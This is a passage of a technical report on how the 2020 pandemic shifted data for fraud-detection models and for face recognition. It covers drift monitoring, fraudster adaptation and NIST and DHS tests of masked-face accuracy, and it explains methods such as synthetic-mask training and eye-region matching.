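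The PSI can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent. Groceries account for 200,000 of the payments but only 100 of the frauds. If all the other fraud moves to groceries, the fraud rate there rises about twentyfold, from 0.05% to about 1%. But because fraud is such a small part of all payments, groceries' share of payments rises only from 20% to 20.2%, and the PSI is about 0.00002.

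Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on 590,540 online transactions covering six months. The monitors tracked the features, the model's scores and the model's confidence. When he added random noise to three features, they detected the change in all five 30-day test periods. He then left the features alone and relabelled more and more of the frauds as genuine. The model's accuracy collapsed, but the monitors detected no change in any period because nothing they tracked had changed. The first result somewhat overstates how well the monitors would work at a bank, because he compared each disturbed month with an undisturbed copy of the same month, and banks don't have such a copy.

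In March 2020 the inputs to fraud models changed so much that any working monitor would have triggered an alert. Deciding how to respond was harder, because dozens of features were drifting at once and some of the drift was harmless.

Monitoring the model's outputs filters out changes in the data that don't affect the scores. Rabanser and colleagues made the best-known case for this approach in the 2019 conference version of their paper, building on earlier work by Lipton and others. They ran old and new data through an existing classifier and tested whether its outputs had the same distribution for both. Across the shifts they tried, this worked better than testing the raw data or several other summaries of it. Their main experiments used small images of digits and everyday objects, so the ranking of methods may differ for payments.

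The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the point at which two distributions of fraud scores differ most. If 2% of payments used to score above 0.5 and now 6% do, the largest gap is at least 0.04. With 10,000 payments in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.019 only 5% of the time, so the change is probably real. With ten million payments in each sample, that threshold falls to about 0.0006, and a large bank would get an alarm almost every day. The bank therefore needs to judge the size of the gap as well as whether it is real.

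An even simpler check is to count the model's decisions. Mejia and Gornet's *Detecting shifts in your data* describes a program that keeps a running count of how often a classifier gives each answer and raises an alarm when the counts differ too much from what the training data would suggest. If a bank normally declines 0.5% of payments and starts declining 1.5%, it has good reason to investigate the same day.

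Rabanser and colleagues also suggested a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The team trains a second model to distinguish new data from old, has people label the examples that model rates most typical of the new data, and checks the original model's accuracy on them. In March 2020 a bank could have picked out the purchases most typical of lockdown, phoned a few hundred of the customers who made them, and learned within days whether its fraud model was misclassifying those purchases.

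### Thieves adapt faster than labels arrive

Honest customers changed their habits because of the virus, but fraudsters change theirs to get past the fraud detector. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes how a blocked fraudster modifies the attack until it works, so that fraud models face almost constant concept drift even without a pandemic.

Thieves switched to groceries, Bizarro's "sugar and rice" fraud, partly because some of the expensive things they used to buy, such as airline tickets, were no longer available. The timing was bad for banks, because any override that let honest people's grocery orders through also let through the thieves' orders. Travel fraudsters could avoid detection in a similar way by buying return tickets.

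Bizarro gave no figures, and Kahn's article appeared on 30 April 2020, when many of the chargebacks from the first weeks of lockdown had not yet arrived. Feedzai may have noticed the change from attempts it blocked or investigators confirmed. Bizarro's remark is better evidence that such fraud existed than of how common it was.

Thieves learn almost immediately whether a payment has worked. Han and colleagues traced one thief who was rejected, tried a new card on the same device, and was rejected again. The thief then changed both the card and the device and succeeded 120 seconds after the first attempt. The bank may need another month to learn that the payment was fraudulent. Other thieves build up a history of routine purchases before misusing an account. That would defeat features, such as Feedzai's, that adjust to a customer's recent behaviour.

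Pechoucek warned that sophisticated hackers might deliberately set off false alarms before an attack, so that analysts would learn to ignore the alerts or relax their defences. In spring 2020, honest people were already setting off false alarms.

In the eighth week of Tan and colleagues' Coinbase data, a coordinated burst of small payments accounted for 206 of the 235 frauds. The periodically retrained model caught 9.2 percentage points more of the burst than the fixed one, but still missed much of it because its latest training data came from before the attack. The researchers allowed only two weeks for labels to settle, which is short compared with the delays at Ant.

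They also had a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the risk of each transaction from 1 to 5 using the customer's recent history. It caught 38.4 points more of the burst than the fixed model, without any labelled examples of the attack. Once a week, another language model analyzed past errors and proposed new rules, and an ordinary program accepted only those that the settled labels supported. With these rules, the system caught 41.7 points more.

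When the language model wrote itself free-form notes about its mistakes instead of using the verified rules, it blocked 14.8% of all transactions rather than 6.1%. The researchers also had to work around missing labels, because nothing records that a payment was wrongly blocked. To decide which blocks to lift, they looked at payments that had scored just below the cut-off and gone through, and assumed that similar blocked payments would have had similar outcomes.

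The results come from one company and a sample with an artificially high share of fraud. The language model also took about 1.4 seconds per transaction, while Ant allows 0.25 seconds for its whole fraud check. Tan and colleagues therefore propose using the language model only for doubtful cases, after a conventional model has screened out the rest.

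## How masks cause wrong rejections and wrong matches

Researchers who test face recognition systems know who is in every photograph, so they can count errors directly. As a result, the effect of masks on face recognition is much better documented than the effect of lockdowns on fraud detection.

If only one of the two photographs being compared shows a mask, a face recognition system tends to reject people it should accept. If both show masks, it may match photographs of two different people.

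### What happens to a masked photograph

Suppose a woman in a blue surgical mask stands at a passport gate, where software compares her face with the uncovered face in her passport photo. The software works in five steps, and the mask can interfere with each of them.

The software first has to find the face in the picture. If it can't, it usually makes no template and has nothing to compare. Ngan and colleagues note that the camera can add to the problem. A camera that sets its own exposure may overexpose the skin around the eyes when the mask is dark and underexpose it when the mask is white. Some cameras also focus by detecting a face, and may miss a masked one.

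The software next aligns the face, rotating and scaling it so that its features fall in standard positions. It usually relies on landmarks such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A mask hides the nose and mouth, so the software has to estimate where those landmarks are, and a bad estimate shifts the whole picture. The software may even select something that isn't a face. In either case, it can still produce a template without showing an error message.

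In the third step, a neural network turns the aligned picture into a template. A network trained on uncovered faces has learned to use the nose and mouth, but on a masked face it computes part of the template from the mask. In *Mask-up*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) found that adding a mask changed which parts of a photograph most influenced VGG-Face, an open-source network. When the network still recognised the person, the influential areas of the masked and uncovered photographs overlapped around the eyes. In the failures, the mask had covered or displaced the areas that might have overlapped. The published examples show only a few faces, so they suggest a cause but don't prove it.

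In the last two steps, the system compares the templates and checks whether their similarity score reaches a threshold. The masked template differs more from the passport's, so the score falls and may no longer reach a threshold meant for uncovered faces.

A moderate fall in match scores can cause a large rise in errors. Suppose the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. If the threshold accepts one in 100,000 different-person pairs and rejects 0.3% of same-person pairs, the averages of the two curves are 7.0 standard deviations apart. If masks lower the average same-person score by 1.1 standard deviations and change nothing else, the system rejects 5% of same-person pairs. If masks lower it by 2.7 standard deviations, the system rejects about half. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, but a fixed threshold has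 the same effect on them.

### NIST's test of 89 algorithms

Ngan and colleagues' July 2020 report covered 89 algorithms that developers had sent to NIST before mid-March. None of the developers had expected a test on masked faces.

The reference photographs were about 1 million pictures from applications for US immigration benefits, taken in offices with good lighting and a white background. The probes were 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. Border staff took these in a hurry, so many faces were tilted or badly lit. The July report describes the whole set as 6.2 million images of 1 million people, but the follow-up report in November lists 2.5 million people in the border pictures alone.

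Nobody had photographed these travellers in masks, so NIST added synthetic masks to the border photographs and left the application photographs unmasked. A program located points on each face and drew a mask of a single colour over it. There were nine versions, made from two shapes. Masks as wide as the face were light blue or black, and rounder ones, like an N95, were all light blue. The top edge of each mask was below the nose, partway up it or near the eyes.

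For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 on uncovered faces and kept it there for the masked ones. These are the false non-match rates of six algorithms with wide, light-blue masks:

| Developer | Uncovered | Mask below the nose | Typical mask | Mask near the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Paravision | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
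| VisionLabs | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 20.3% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 44.6% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

For the most accurate algorithms, the false non-match rate rose from about 0.3% to about 5% when masks were worn highest on the face, hiding around 70% of it. Some algorithms that had wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of uncovered faces rejected 20% to 50% of masked ones. Accuracy on uncovered faces did not reliably predict accuracy on masked faces. For example, Paravision's algorithm ranked 31st without masks and second with them.

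For the median algorithm, the false non-match rate rose by a factor of about 10 with the mask below the nose, 25 with a typical mask and 36 with the mask near the eyes. The three medians cover different sets of algorithms because NIST lacked the time to run every algorithm on every mask. It ran only 21 on the wide, light-blue mask that reached the eyes.

Wide masks caused up to about twice as many wrong rejections as round ones, probably because they cover more of the face. Colour also had a large effect, though NIST doesn't know why. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, but Dahua's did better, rejecting 11.9% of people in typical black masks and 17.8% in light-blue ones. This was mainly because it failed to make a template from 12.6% of the light-blue-masked photographs, compared with 5.7% of the black-masked ones. In NIST's November test, which added red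 and white masks, a newer algorithm from CyberLink rejected 42.9% of people in red masks but only 13.2% in white.

NIST also recorded how often each algorithm failed to make a template, using 10,000 photographs for each type of mask. With typical light-blue masks, 3DiVi's algorithm failed 60% of the time, which accounts for most of its 68% false non-match rate. Idemia's made a template from more than 99% of the photographs but still wrongly rejected 65% of people, so its errors arose later, in the alignment, the template or the comparison. Even Deepglint's algorithm, the most accurate on masked faces, failed to make a template from about 3% of photographs with the highest masks, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of its wrong rejections.

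### Why trying again may not help

A traveller whom the gate rejects can usually look straight at the camera and try again. If 5% of travellers fail the first attempt, and the second has an independent 5% chance of failing, only 0.25% fail both. Retrying works well when a turned head or a passing shadow caused the failure. But if the software can't recognise a traveller from the part of the face above the mask, a second photograph in the same mask will probably fail too. In the worst case, the same 5% of travellers fail every attempt.

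Ngan and colleagues gave this warning but no figures for repeated attempts. They did test a practical remedy, asking the traveller to pull the mask just below her nose for a moment. Compared with wearing the mask near the eyes, this reduced wrong rejections from 4.6% to 0.8% for Deepglint's algorithm and from 20.3% to 3.3% for Dahua's.

### The "best" algorithms and the 5% to 50% range

In the NIST study, the most accurate algorithms failed on about 5% of masked faces, and many otherwise competent ones failed on 20% to 50%. Many accounts repeat an error from the opening paragraph of NIST's own news release of 27 July 2020, which says that even the best algorithms failed on 5% to 50%. The same release gives the correct figures further down.

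The 5% is also close to a worst case for the leading algorithms, because it applies to the highest mask. With a typical mask, Deepglint's and Paravision's algorithms rejected fewer than 3% of people. Idemia's error rate was 65%, above the 50% given as the upper end. A few of the 89 algorithms came from universities, although the release calls them all commercial.

An airport normally runs a single algorithm, so the range across all 89 is of little use for predicting errors at a particular gate. A gate with Deepglint's software would have wrongly rejected about 24 of every 1,000 travellers in typical masks, and a gate with Idemia's about 647.

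### Unfamiliar pictures and missing information

Training on masked faces can reduce the covariate shift, but it can't recover what the mask hides. Suppose two sisters have the same eyes and forehead but different noses and mouths. Software can tell them apart when their faces are uncovered, but if one of them puts on a mask, her photograph no longer shows the features that distinguish her from her sister.

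NIST's results suggest that, for many algorithms, weaknesses in the software caused most of the wrong rejections of masked faces. Deepglint's and Dahua's algorithms were almost equally accurate on uncovered faces, and both were tested on the same masked photographs. With typical masks, Deepglint's wrongly rejected 2.4% of people and Dahua's 17.8%. Deepglint's algorithm achieved its rate using only the visible part of the face, so missing information can't explain the gap of about 15 percentage points.

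It is harder to tell how much of the 2.4% is due to missing information. Deepglint's developers had not expected NIST to test masked faces, so better training might have lowered the figure further. Error rates rose when masks covered more of the face, which is consistent with a loss of information, but those faces were also less like the ones in the training data. Tests on people help separate these two explanations, because by 2021 people had plenty of experience with masked faces.

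### Tests with real masks

Synthetic masks fit every face neatly and have no folds, patterns or shadows. Damer, Grebe and colleagues (2020) used real masks in *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance*. They asked 24 people to film themselves at home with a webcam on three days, with and without a mask of their choice. The uncovered pictures from the first day served as references, and the other two days supplied 480 uncovered and 960 masked probes to compare with them.

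The team tested two academic models, ArcFace and SphereFace, and a commercial program, Neurotechnology's MegaMatcher. The table gives the false non-match rate at a threshold where the false match rate was at most 0.1%. The false non-match rate covers only photographs from which the system could make a template. The last column gives the share of masked photographs from which it could not.

| System | Wrongly rejected, uncovered | Wrongly rejected, masked | No template, masked |
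|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| SphereFace | 0.2% | 50.0% | 4.8% |
| MegaMatcher | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

MegaMatcher looks almost unaffected by masks in the middle columns because they leave out the photographs it couldn't use. Counting those as rejections, as NIST does, raises its wrong-rejection rate to about 3.4% and ArcFace's to about 9.8%. Most of MegaMatcher's failures therefore happened before it compared any faces.

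Its average score for two photographs of the same person also fell, from 110.8 to 69.5, while the average for different people stayed close to 2.3. Few of the lower scores fell below the threshold in this small test. Damer and colleagues expected more errors in a harder test, and NIST's results support this. NIST used hurried border photographs and a false match rate 100 times stricter, and an algorithm from the same company rejected about a third of people in typical masks. The two tests may have used different versions of the software.

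The sample is too small to give precise error rates. The 960 masked probes came from only 24 people, so each person supplied about 4% of them. One participant with an awkward mask could account for most of the missing templates. All three systems missed more faces when participants turned on the room lights, perhaps because of reflections and shadows.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a larger test at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, an annual trial of face recognition products. The test covered 60 combinations of camera and matching software and involved 582 volunteers from 60 countries, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*. The volunteers wore their own masks (DHS presentation, 2020). Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* (2021) reports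 that the median system identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, and that the best identified 96% of masked people.

The median failure rate therefore rose from 7% to 23%, about threefold, compared with NIST's 25-fold increase. DHS's starting rate was much higher because it tested whole systems, including cameras that sometimes failed to take a usable picture. When DHS repeated the test in 2021 with 601 people, three-quarters of all errors happened while the photograph was being taken, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022).

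### How people compare with the software

When a gate rejects a traveller, an officer usually takes over, so it matters whether people cope better with masks than software does. In *Masked Face Recognition* (2021), Damer, Boutros and colleagues expanded the earlier collection of photographs to cover 48 people and showed pairs of the pictures to 12 experts. The experts were current or former developers of biometric systems, not border guards. They rated each pair from 0 (certainly different people) to 10 (certainly the same person). For each combination of masked and uncovered pictures, they judged 480 same-person and 1,440 different-person pairs.

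The team repeated the whole exercise with a tight crop around the face and a slightly wider one that showed more of the hair. It reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common:

| | Both uncovered | One real mask | One synthetic mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, tight crop | 0% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Experts, wide crop | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
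| MegaMatcher | 0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| SphereFace | 2.5% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| VGG-Face | 2.4% | 18.9% | 7.7% |

The experts made no errors on uncovered faces but made some on masked ones, even though they knew what a mask was and could ignore it. This supports the idea that masks remove useful information. Their mistakes also followed the same pattern as the software's. With the tight crop, their average rating for same-person pairs fell from 9.9 to 9.2, while the average for different people barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.22.

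With the wide crop, the experts did better than every program. But the participants had taken all their photographs within a few weeks, so their hair had hardly changed. A passport photograph may be years old, and an officer who relied on hair could easily make a mistake. The tight crop is probably a fairer guide to a border check, and with it the experts did worse than MegaMatcher and about as well as ArcFace. The programs' figures again leave out photographs that produced no template, which removed about 4% of comparisons for the three academic models when the masks were real.

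People without such experience may do much worse. Jaiswal and colleagues showed 85 volunteers a masked photograph of a celebrity beside three unmasked ones, one of which showed the same person. With no time limit, the volunteers gave the right photograph one of the top two ratings in only about eight of 20 cases (40%). This result isn't comparable with the experts' because the pictures were small and of poor quality, and the volunteers weren't told that each set contained exactly one match. Still, it is a reason to doubt that reviewers without experience are an adequate backup.

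The last column of the table is relevant to NIST's method because Damer and colleagues drew their synthetic masks by NIST's procedure. At the equal error rate, the experts and all four programs did better with synthetic masks than with real ones, though the difference was very small for SphereFace. At some stricter thresholds, synthetic masks were harder. For example, with a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace rejected 5.5% of people in synthetic masks and 4.3% in real ones. On balance, NIST's figures may somewhat understate the errors that real masks cause, but 48 people are too few to calculate a correction.

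### When both people wear masks

Ngan and colleagues found in July that when only one of the two photographs showed a masked face, the false match rate usually fell, but by less than half. One reason is that a masked face looks less like any unmasked face, including the same person's. Part of the drop also comes from NIST's scoring. NIST gives a low score to any comparison without a usable template, such as when the software can't find a face, so these comparisons don't add false matches. At a fixed threshold, an impostor with a stolen passport would therefore generally gain nothing by wearing a mask.

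The opposite happened when both photographs showed masks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) covers 152 algorithms and includes a test with masks drawn on both pictures. An airport could make such comparisons if it photographed masked passengers at check-in and used those pictures to recognise them at later checkpoints.

When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms had a false match rate 10 to 100 times higher than with one mask or none, at the same threshold. A system set to accept one stranger in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Many algorithms also wrongly rejected fewer people than when only one photograph showed a mask, so an airport that judged its system by how many passengers it turned away would have thought the system had improved when it had become less secure.

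NIST reported the increase but did not explain it. The most likely explanation is that masks look alike. A network that has not learned to ignore masks may treat a blue shape in the same place in both pictures as a similarity between the faces.

The scores from Damer and colleagues' 2021 study fit this explanation. When both people wore real masks, MegaMatcher's average score for pairs of different people was 6.7, compared with 1.7 when only one did. Its average for same-person pairs also rose, from 67 to 102. The experts' average rating for different people rose slightly too, from 0.22 to 0.31 with the tight crop. Damer and colleagues suggest that similar masks make two strangers look more alike, while different masks make two pictures of the same person look less alike.

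Hiding the lower face does not have to increase false matches. Two of the newer algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, had about the same false match rate with no masks, one mask or two. False matches also became rarer when only one of the two faces was masked, although such a pair has only the upper face in common. This is evidence against the possibility that false matches increase with two masks because strangers differ less around the eyes than across the whole face.

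NIST drew its masks in a few standard shapes and plain colours, which may have made strangers look more alike than their own masks would have. But many people wore nearly identical surgical masks during the pandemic, so the same problem probably occurred outside NIST's tests too.

Damer and colleagues' equal error rates don't show how often a system would make mistakes if it kept its old threshold, as working systems usually do. The rates are calculated with a new threshold for each condition. MegaMatcher's was only 0.04% when both people wore real masks, lower than the 1.0% when only one did.

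### What a higher false match rate does to a search

A small false match rate matters more when a system searches a list of people instead of checking one passport. Suppose a system compares a masked stranger with 1,000 people on a watch list whose stored photographs also show masks. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^1000

| Illustrative case | False match rate per comparison | Chance of a false match among 1,000 people |
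|---|---|---|
| Threshold works as intended | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| Both masked, rate 10 times higher | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Both masked, rate 100 times higher | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

In the last case, most strangers would match somebody on the list. The operator could prevent this by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more of the people who are on it.

Both NIST reports measured only one-to-one comparisons, not searches. The comparisons in a real search are also not independent. Someone in a common blue mask might resemble many people on the list, while someone in a patterned mask might resemble none. False matches would then be concentrated in fewer searches, and the chance that a search produces at least one would be lower than the table suggests. Many stored photographs also predate the pandemic and show uncovered faces, so the one-mask result applies to them.

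### Unequal effects across groups

In both 2020 reports, NIST postponed breaking down its results by race, sex or age, so the largest tests of masked faces don't show which groups were most affected.

DHS officials reported that, without masks, 32 of the 60 systems in the department's 2020 test met its target of a 95% success rate for white volunteers, but only 22 met it for Black volunteers. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that racial gaps widened with masks, even among the better systems. One suggested cause, reported by Biometric Update, is that masks disrupt the contrast in a picture, especially when a bright white mask is next to darker skin. NIST also warned that a white mask could cause a camera to underexpose the rest of the face.

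The 2021 test had a smaller gap. Systems correctly matched 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of people with darker skin, and error rates were 3% higher for women than for men. Biometric Update doesn't say whether these figures are for masked faces, uncovered faces or both. The best system made no errors matching women or people with darker skin, so the gaps were avoidable.

Jaiswal and colleagues found much larger differences between products. They drew a mask on each picture in five sets of photographs, then tested whether four commercial and nine open-source systems could match it to the original. On 597 studio-quality photographs of Americans, Amazon's Rekognition matched every face, so it had no gap between groups. Face++, another commercial service, was 57 percentage points less accurate for Black men than for white men when the drawn mask was blue cloth.

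Some of the study's other gaps are harder to interpret because they compare the best result for any combination of group and mask with the worst. The largest, 87 points for ArcFace, is the difference between Latino men in surgical masks and Black men in N95 masks, so it mixes the effects of race and mask type.

The test also can't show whether masks widened an existing gap. Without the mask, each photograph would be identical to its reference, so the test has no meaningful result without masks for comparison. DHS photographed the same volunteers with and without masks, so its test is better evidence on this question.

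### Failures in use

Accounts of masks defeating systems in everyday use are less detailed than the laboratory tests. One of the clearest is about Retail Vision, a system that the data analytics company Teradata sold to retailers. It located people in store video and analysed what they were doing and even their emotions, but it depended on finding their faces. Gizmodo reported that its performance dropped dramatically once most shoppers wore masks. Atif Kureishy, a Teradata vice president, blamed missed detections, which occur before a system tries to identify anyone, but gave no figures.

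At borders, staff could ask people to uncover their faces. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS-MdTF event focuses on facial recognition of mask-wearing pandemic travelers* quotes Arun Vemury, who directed biometric technology at DHS's science office, as saying that identity checks generally needed a visible face. He called having travellers take their masks off and put them back on "not an ideal solution", and the 2020 test was meant to avoid exposing travellers and staff to infection. Asking travellers to uncover their faces may also explain why so few counts of masked travellers rejected at real gates have been published, because the software seldom had to match a masked face where officers had people lower their masks first.

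## Making face recognition work on masked faces

Asking travellers to lower their masks was a stopgap. For a more lasting fix, developers could immediately start drawing masks on the millions of labelled photographs they already had. If software draws a mask on a photograph of Ann, the new picture still shows Ann, so the original label is still correct. Developers didn't have to wait for labels the way banks had to wait for chargebacks.

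Photographs of people in real masks were scarce. *A Comprehensive Survey of Masked Faces* (Mahmoud, Kasem and Kang, 2024) describes one of the largest public collections, which has 5,000 masked pictures of 525 people. Public collections of uncovered faces contain millions of pictures, and a program could add masks to them.

### Drawing masks on old photographs

Anwar and Raychowdhury (2020), in *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication*, published a free program for this called MaskTheFace. It works in three steps:

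1. It finds the face, estimates how far the head is tilted, and locates the six facial features it needs to place a mask.
2. It takes a picture of a mask from its library, in the version drawn for that head angle. The library has about 100 variations, including surgical, N95 and cloth masks in different colours and patterns.
3. It stretches the mask until it lines up with the six features, then lays it over the face, allowing for the lighting.

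The researchers selected 42 photographs of each of 8,631 people from a public collection, 362,502 in all. They ran the program to add a random mask to each face, then combined the masked pictures with the originals so that the network would still learn to recognise uncovered faces. The combined set had 697,084 pictures, so the program had masked about 92% of the photographs.

They then trained two copies of FaceNet, a well-known face recognition network, one on the originals alone and the other on the combined set. Each took about 42 hours on a workstation with a consumer graphics card.

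### Training masked and uncovered faces to match

A system can recognise Ann in a mask if the template of her masked face is close to the template of her uncovered face. Training therefore has to make the distance between the two as small as possible while keeping different people's templates apart. Without the second requirement, a network could minimise the distance by giving everyone the same template.

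FaceNet does this with groups of three pictures, called triplets. One picture is the anchor, a. The second, p, shows the same person, and the third, n, shows somebody else. If f(x) is the template of picture x, the loss for one triplet is:

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The loss is zero when the squared distance from the anchor to the stranger's template exceeds the squared distance to the same person's template by at least the margin α. Suppose a is Ann's uncovered face, p is Ann in a blue mask, and n is Beth. If the squared distance from a to p is 1.4, the squared distance from a to n is 1.1 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.5. Training changes the network to reduce the loss, which pulls Ann's two templates together and pushes Beth's away. A triplet can also show Ann and Beth in identical masks, which trains the network not to treat a shared mask as evidence that two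 faces belong to the same person.

Anwar and Raychowdhury tested both networks on a standard set of photographs in five versions, one uncovered and four with different drawn masks. Using each version as both reference and probe gave 25 combinations. They allowed a false match rate of 0.1%. The network trained on uncovered faces accepted about 86% of same-person pairs when both faces were uncovered, but only about 30% in the worst case, an uncovered reference and a probe in an N95 mask. The network trained on the combined set did about equally well on all 25 combinations, and its average acceptance rate for same-person pairs was about 38 percentage points higher.

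Part of that gain came from the threshold, which the researchers set on uncovered faces for the first network and on masked faces for the second. Both networks were also weak by commercial standards. Even on uncovered faces, the first wrongly rejected about 14% of same-person pairs, while the best algorithms in NIST's tests rejected about 0.3% at a false match rate 100 times lower. The experiment shows that the fix works, but a more accurate product would have less to gain in absolute terms.

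The team also had each network sort a small collection of real masked faces into groups by person. The network trained on uncovered faces sometimes grouped different people together because they wore similar masks. The retrained network stopped doing this, though it still put a few pictures with the wrong person. This supports the explanation that a network trained on uncovered faces falsely matches strangers in similar masks because it treats the mask as part of the face.

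Templates from a retrained network can't be compared with templates from the old one, so an operator has to recompute every stored template from the original photographs. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its review of the field a 2021 design that avoids this. The design leaves the old network unchanged and trains a small extra one to convert the template of a masked face into something closer to the template of the same person's uncovered face.

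### Comparing only the eyes

Another approach is to ignore the mask and compare only the periocular region, the part of the face around the eyes. Ngan and colleagues outlined in November 2020 how a system could do this without losing accuracy on uncovered faces:

1. A mask detector checks each picture.
2. If the face is uncovered, the system computes two templates, one from the whole face and one from the eye region.
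3. If the face is masked, it computes only the eye-region template.
4. It compares whole-face templates when both faces are uncovered, and eye-region templates otherwise.

A passport photograph would therefore have two templates, and the traveller's mask would determine which one the gate used.

The most eye-catching result for eye-region matching comes from Queiroz, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Biometrics in the Time of Pandemic*, whose full title says that a 40% degradation can be reduced to 2%. They trained a network to judge whether two pictures showed the same person, using a loss that works on pairs instead of triplets:

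L = Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(m − D, 0)²

D is the distance between the two templates, and Y is 1 if the pictures show the same person and 0 if they don't. The first term pulls the same person's templates together. The second pushes different people's apart until they are at least m from each other. The percentages in the study are accuracy, meaning the share of all pairs, same-person and different-person, that the network judged correctly:

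| Pictures used for training | Accuracy, both uncovered | Accuracy, one masked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole faces, both uncovered | 99.78% | 63.00% |
| Whole faces, one masked | 98.80% | 98.42% |
| Eye region only, both uncovered | 99.90% | 99.34% |

The "40%" is the drop in the first row, from 99.78% to 63.00%, or 36.78 percentage points. Cropping the pictures to the eye region nearly eliminated the drop and required no masked pictures for training. Training on masked faces worked almost as well.

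The "2%" is harder to trace. In the abstract it is 1.79%, attributed to a method that combines ordinary and thermal cameras. The conclusion gives an accuracy of 98.21%, which is 1.79 points short of 100%, but that accuracy doesn't appear in the main results tables. The thermal method did much worse. It used a generative network to draw the hidden lower face from a thermal picture, then joined the drawing to the visible upper face. When the system had to pick the right person from a group of volunteers, accuracy on masked faces rose only from 41.9% to 47.0%. The results varied so much between repeated runs that this gain may be due to chance.

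The eye-region test was also unusually easy. The uncovered pictures came from a collection of 70,000 photographs of different people, and the masked ones were the same photographs with masks drawn on. Many same-person pairs therefore seem to have been a single photograph with and without a mask, so their eye regions would have been almost identical. At a border, the two pictures may be taken years apart, in different lighting and with different cameras, so the 99.34% result is weak evidence of how well eye-region matching would work there.

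The same flaw makes the 63% more surprising, because the network trained on whole faces failed on many pairs even though the upper half of the face was nearly unchanged. Missing information can't explain those failures, since the network trained on eye regions judged almost all pairs of the same kind correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues' survey covers three main approaches. One is to draw the hidden part of the face, as the thermal method did. The drawn nose and mouth can look convincing, but they are a guess based on other people's faces. The other two approaches are to ignore the masked area and to train on whole masked faces so that the network learns which parts to rely on.

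### Separate thresholds

A system with a mask detector can also use different thresholds depending on whether neither, one or both of the faces being compared are masked. To set them, the operator compares many pairs of different people in each of the three cases and chooses the thresholds that give the same false match rate in all three.

Raising the threshold improves security most when both people wear masks, because most algorithms then make 10 to 100 times as many false matches at an unchanged threshold. In the bell-curve example from the last section, a hundredfold increase means strangers' scores have risen by about 1.2 standard deviations. Raising the threshold by the same amount brings the false match rate back to one in 100,000, but the system will also reject more people who are telling the truth about who they are.

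A separate threshold helps less when a masked traveller has an uncovered passport photograph. The mask lowers her own score but also slightly lowers strangers' scores, so the operator can safely lower the threshold only slightly. If a mask halves the false match rate, the threshold can fall by about 0.15 standard deviations. In the bell-curve example, that reduces wrong rejections from 5% to about 3.6%. Any further reduction has to come from better templates.

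The false match rates of the Idemia and Pensees algorithms barely changed with masks, so an airport using either could keep a single threshold for masked and unmasked faces, even if it didn't know who was masked.

### How much the algorithms improved in 2020

For its November 2020 report, NIST tested 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. On masked faces, their median false non-match rate was about 25% lower than that of the pre-pandemic algorithms. Some developers cut their error rates to a tenth of what they had been. In a presentation that October, Ngan (2020) showed an example in which the rate of wrong rejections with typical masks fell from 43% before the pandemic to 5% in July.

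In the best cases, the false non-match rate was 2.4% to 5% with masks, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% without. Ngan and colleagues likened the masked results to the best results on uncovered faces in mid-2017, so masks had set the leading algorithms back about three years.

Most of the progress in 2020 came from weaker algorithms catching up. With masks worn highest on the face, the best error rate was still about 5%, as in July, and some pre-pandemic algorithms remained among the most accurate. Many new algorithms still did poorly on masked faces. Several wrongly rejected 10% to 40% of them, but fewer than 1% of uncovered faces.

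NIST did not know which developers had designed their algorithms for masks, and face recognition was improving anyway. But masks now raised error rates by a smaller factor, which suggests that some developers had. With a typical mask, the median algorithm's false non-match rate rose about 20-fold, compared with 25-fold for the earlier group. With the mask below the nose, it rose about sixfold, compared with tenfold. These medians cover different sets of developers, so the before-and-after results for a single developer are stronger evidence. A tenfold improvement is far more than face recognition normally achieves within a few months.

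### From drawn masks to real ones

NIST also used drawn masks, so its results can't show whether an algorithm had learned to handle masks in general or only neat, plain-coloured shapes. *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, NIST's announcement of the November results, advised owners to test their systems on people in real masks.

Anwar and Raychowdhury collected 269 pictures of 53 celebrities and politicians from the internet, some showing people in real masks, and called the collection MFR2. Many of the masks had colours and textures that their network had never seen. Training on drawn masks still raised the share of same-person pairs that the network accepted by about 34 percentage points, close to the 38-point gain when the test masks were also drawn.

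The test is too small to reveal much about security. It has 424 pairs of different people, so a single false match would give a false match rate of 0.24%. The training photographs also came from a collection made up largely of public figures, so they may include some of the people in the test.

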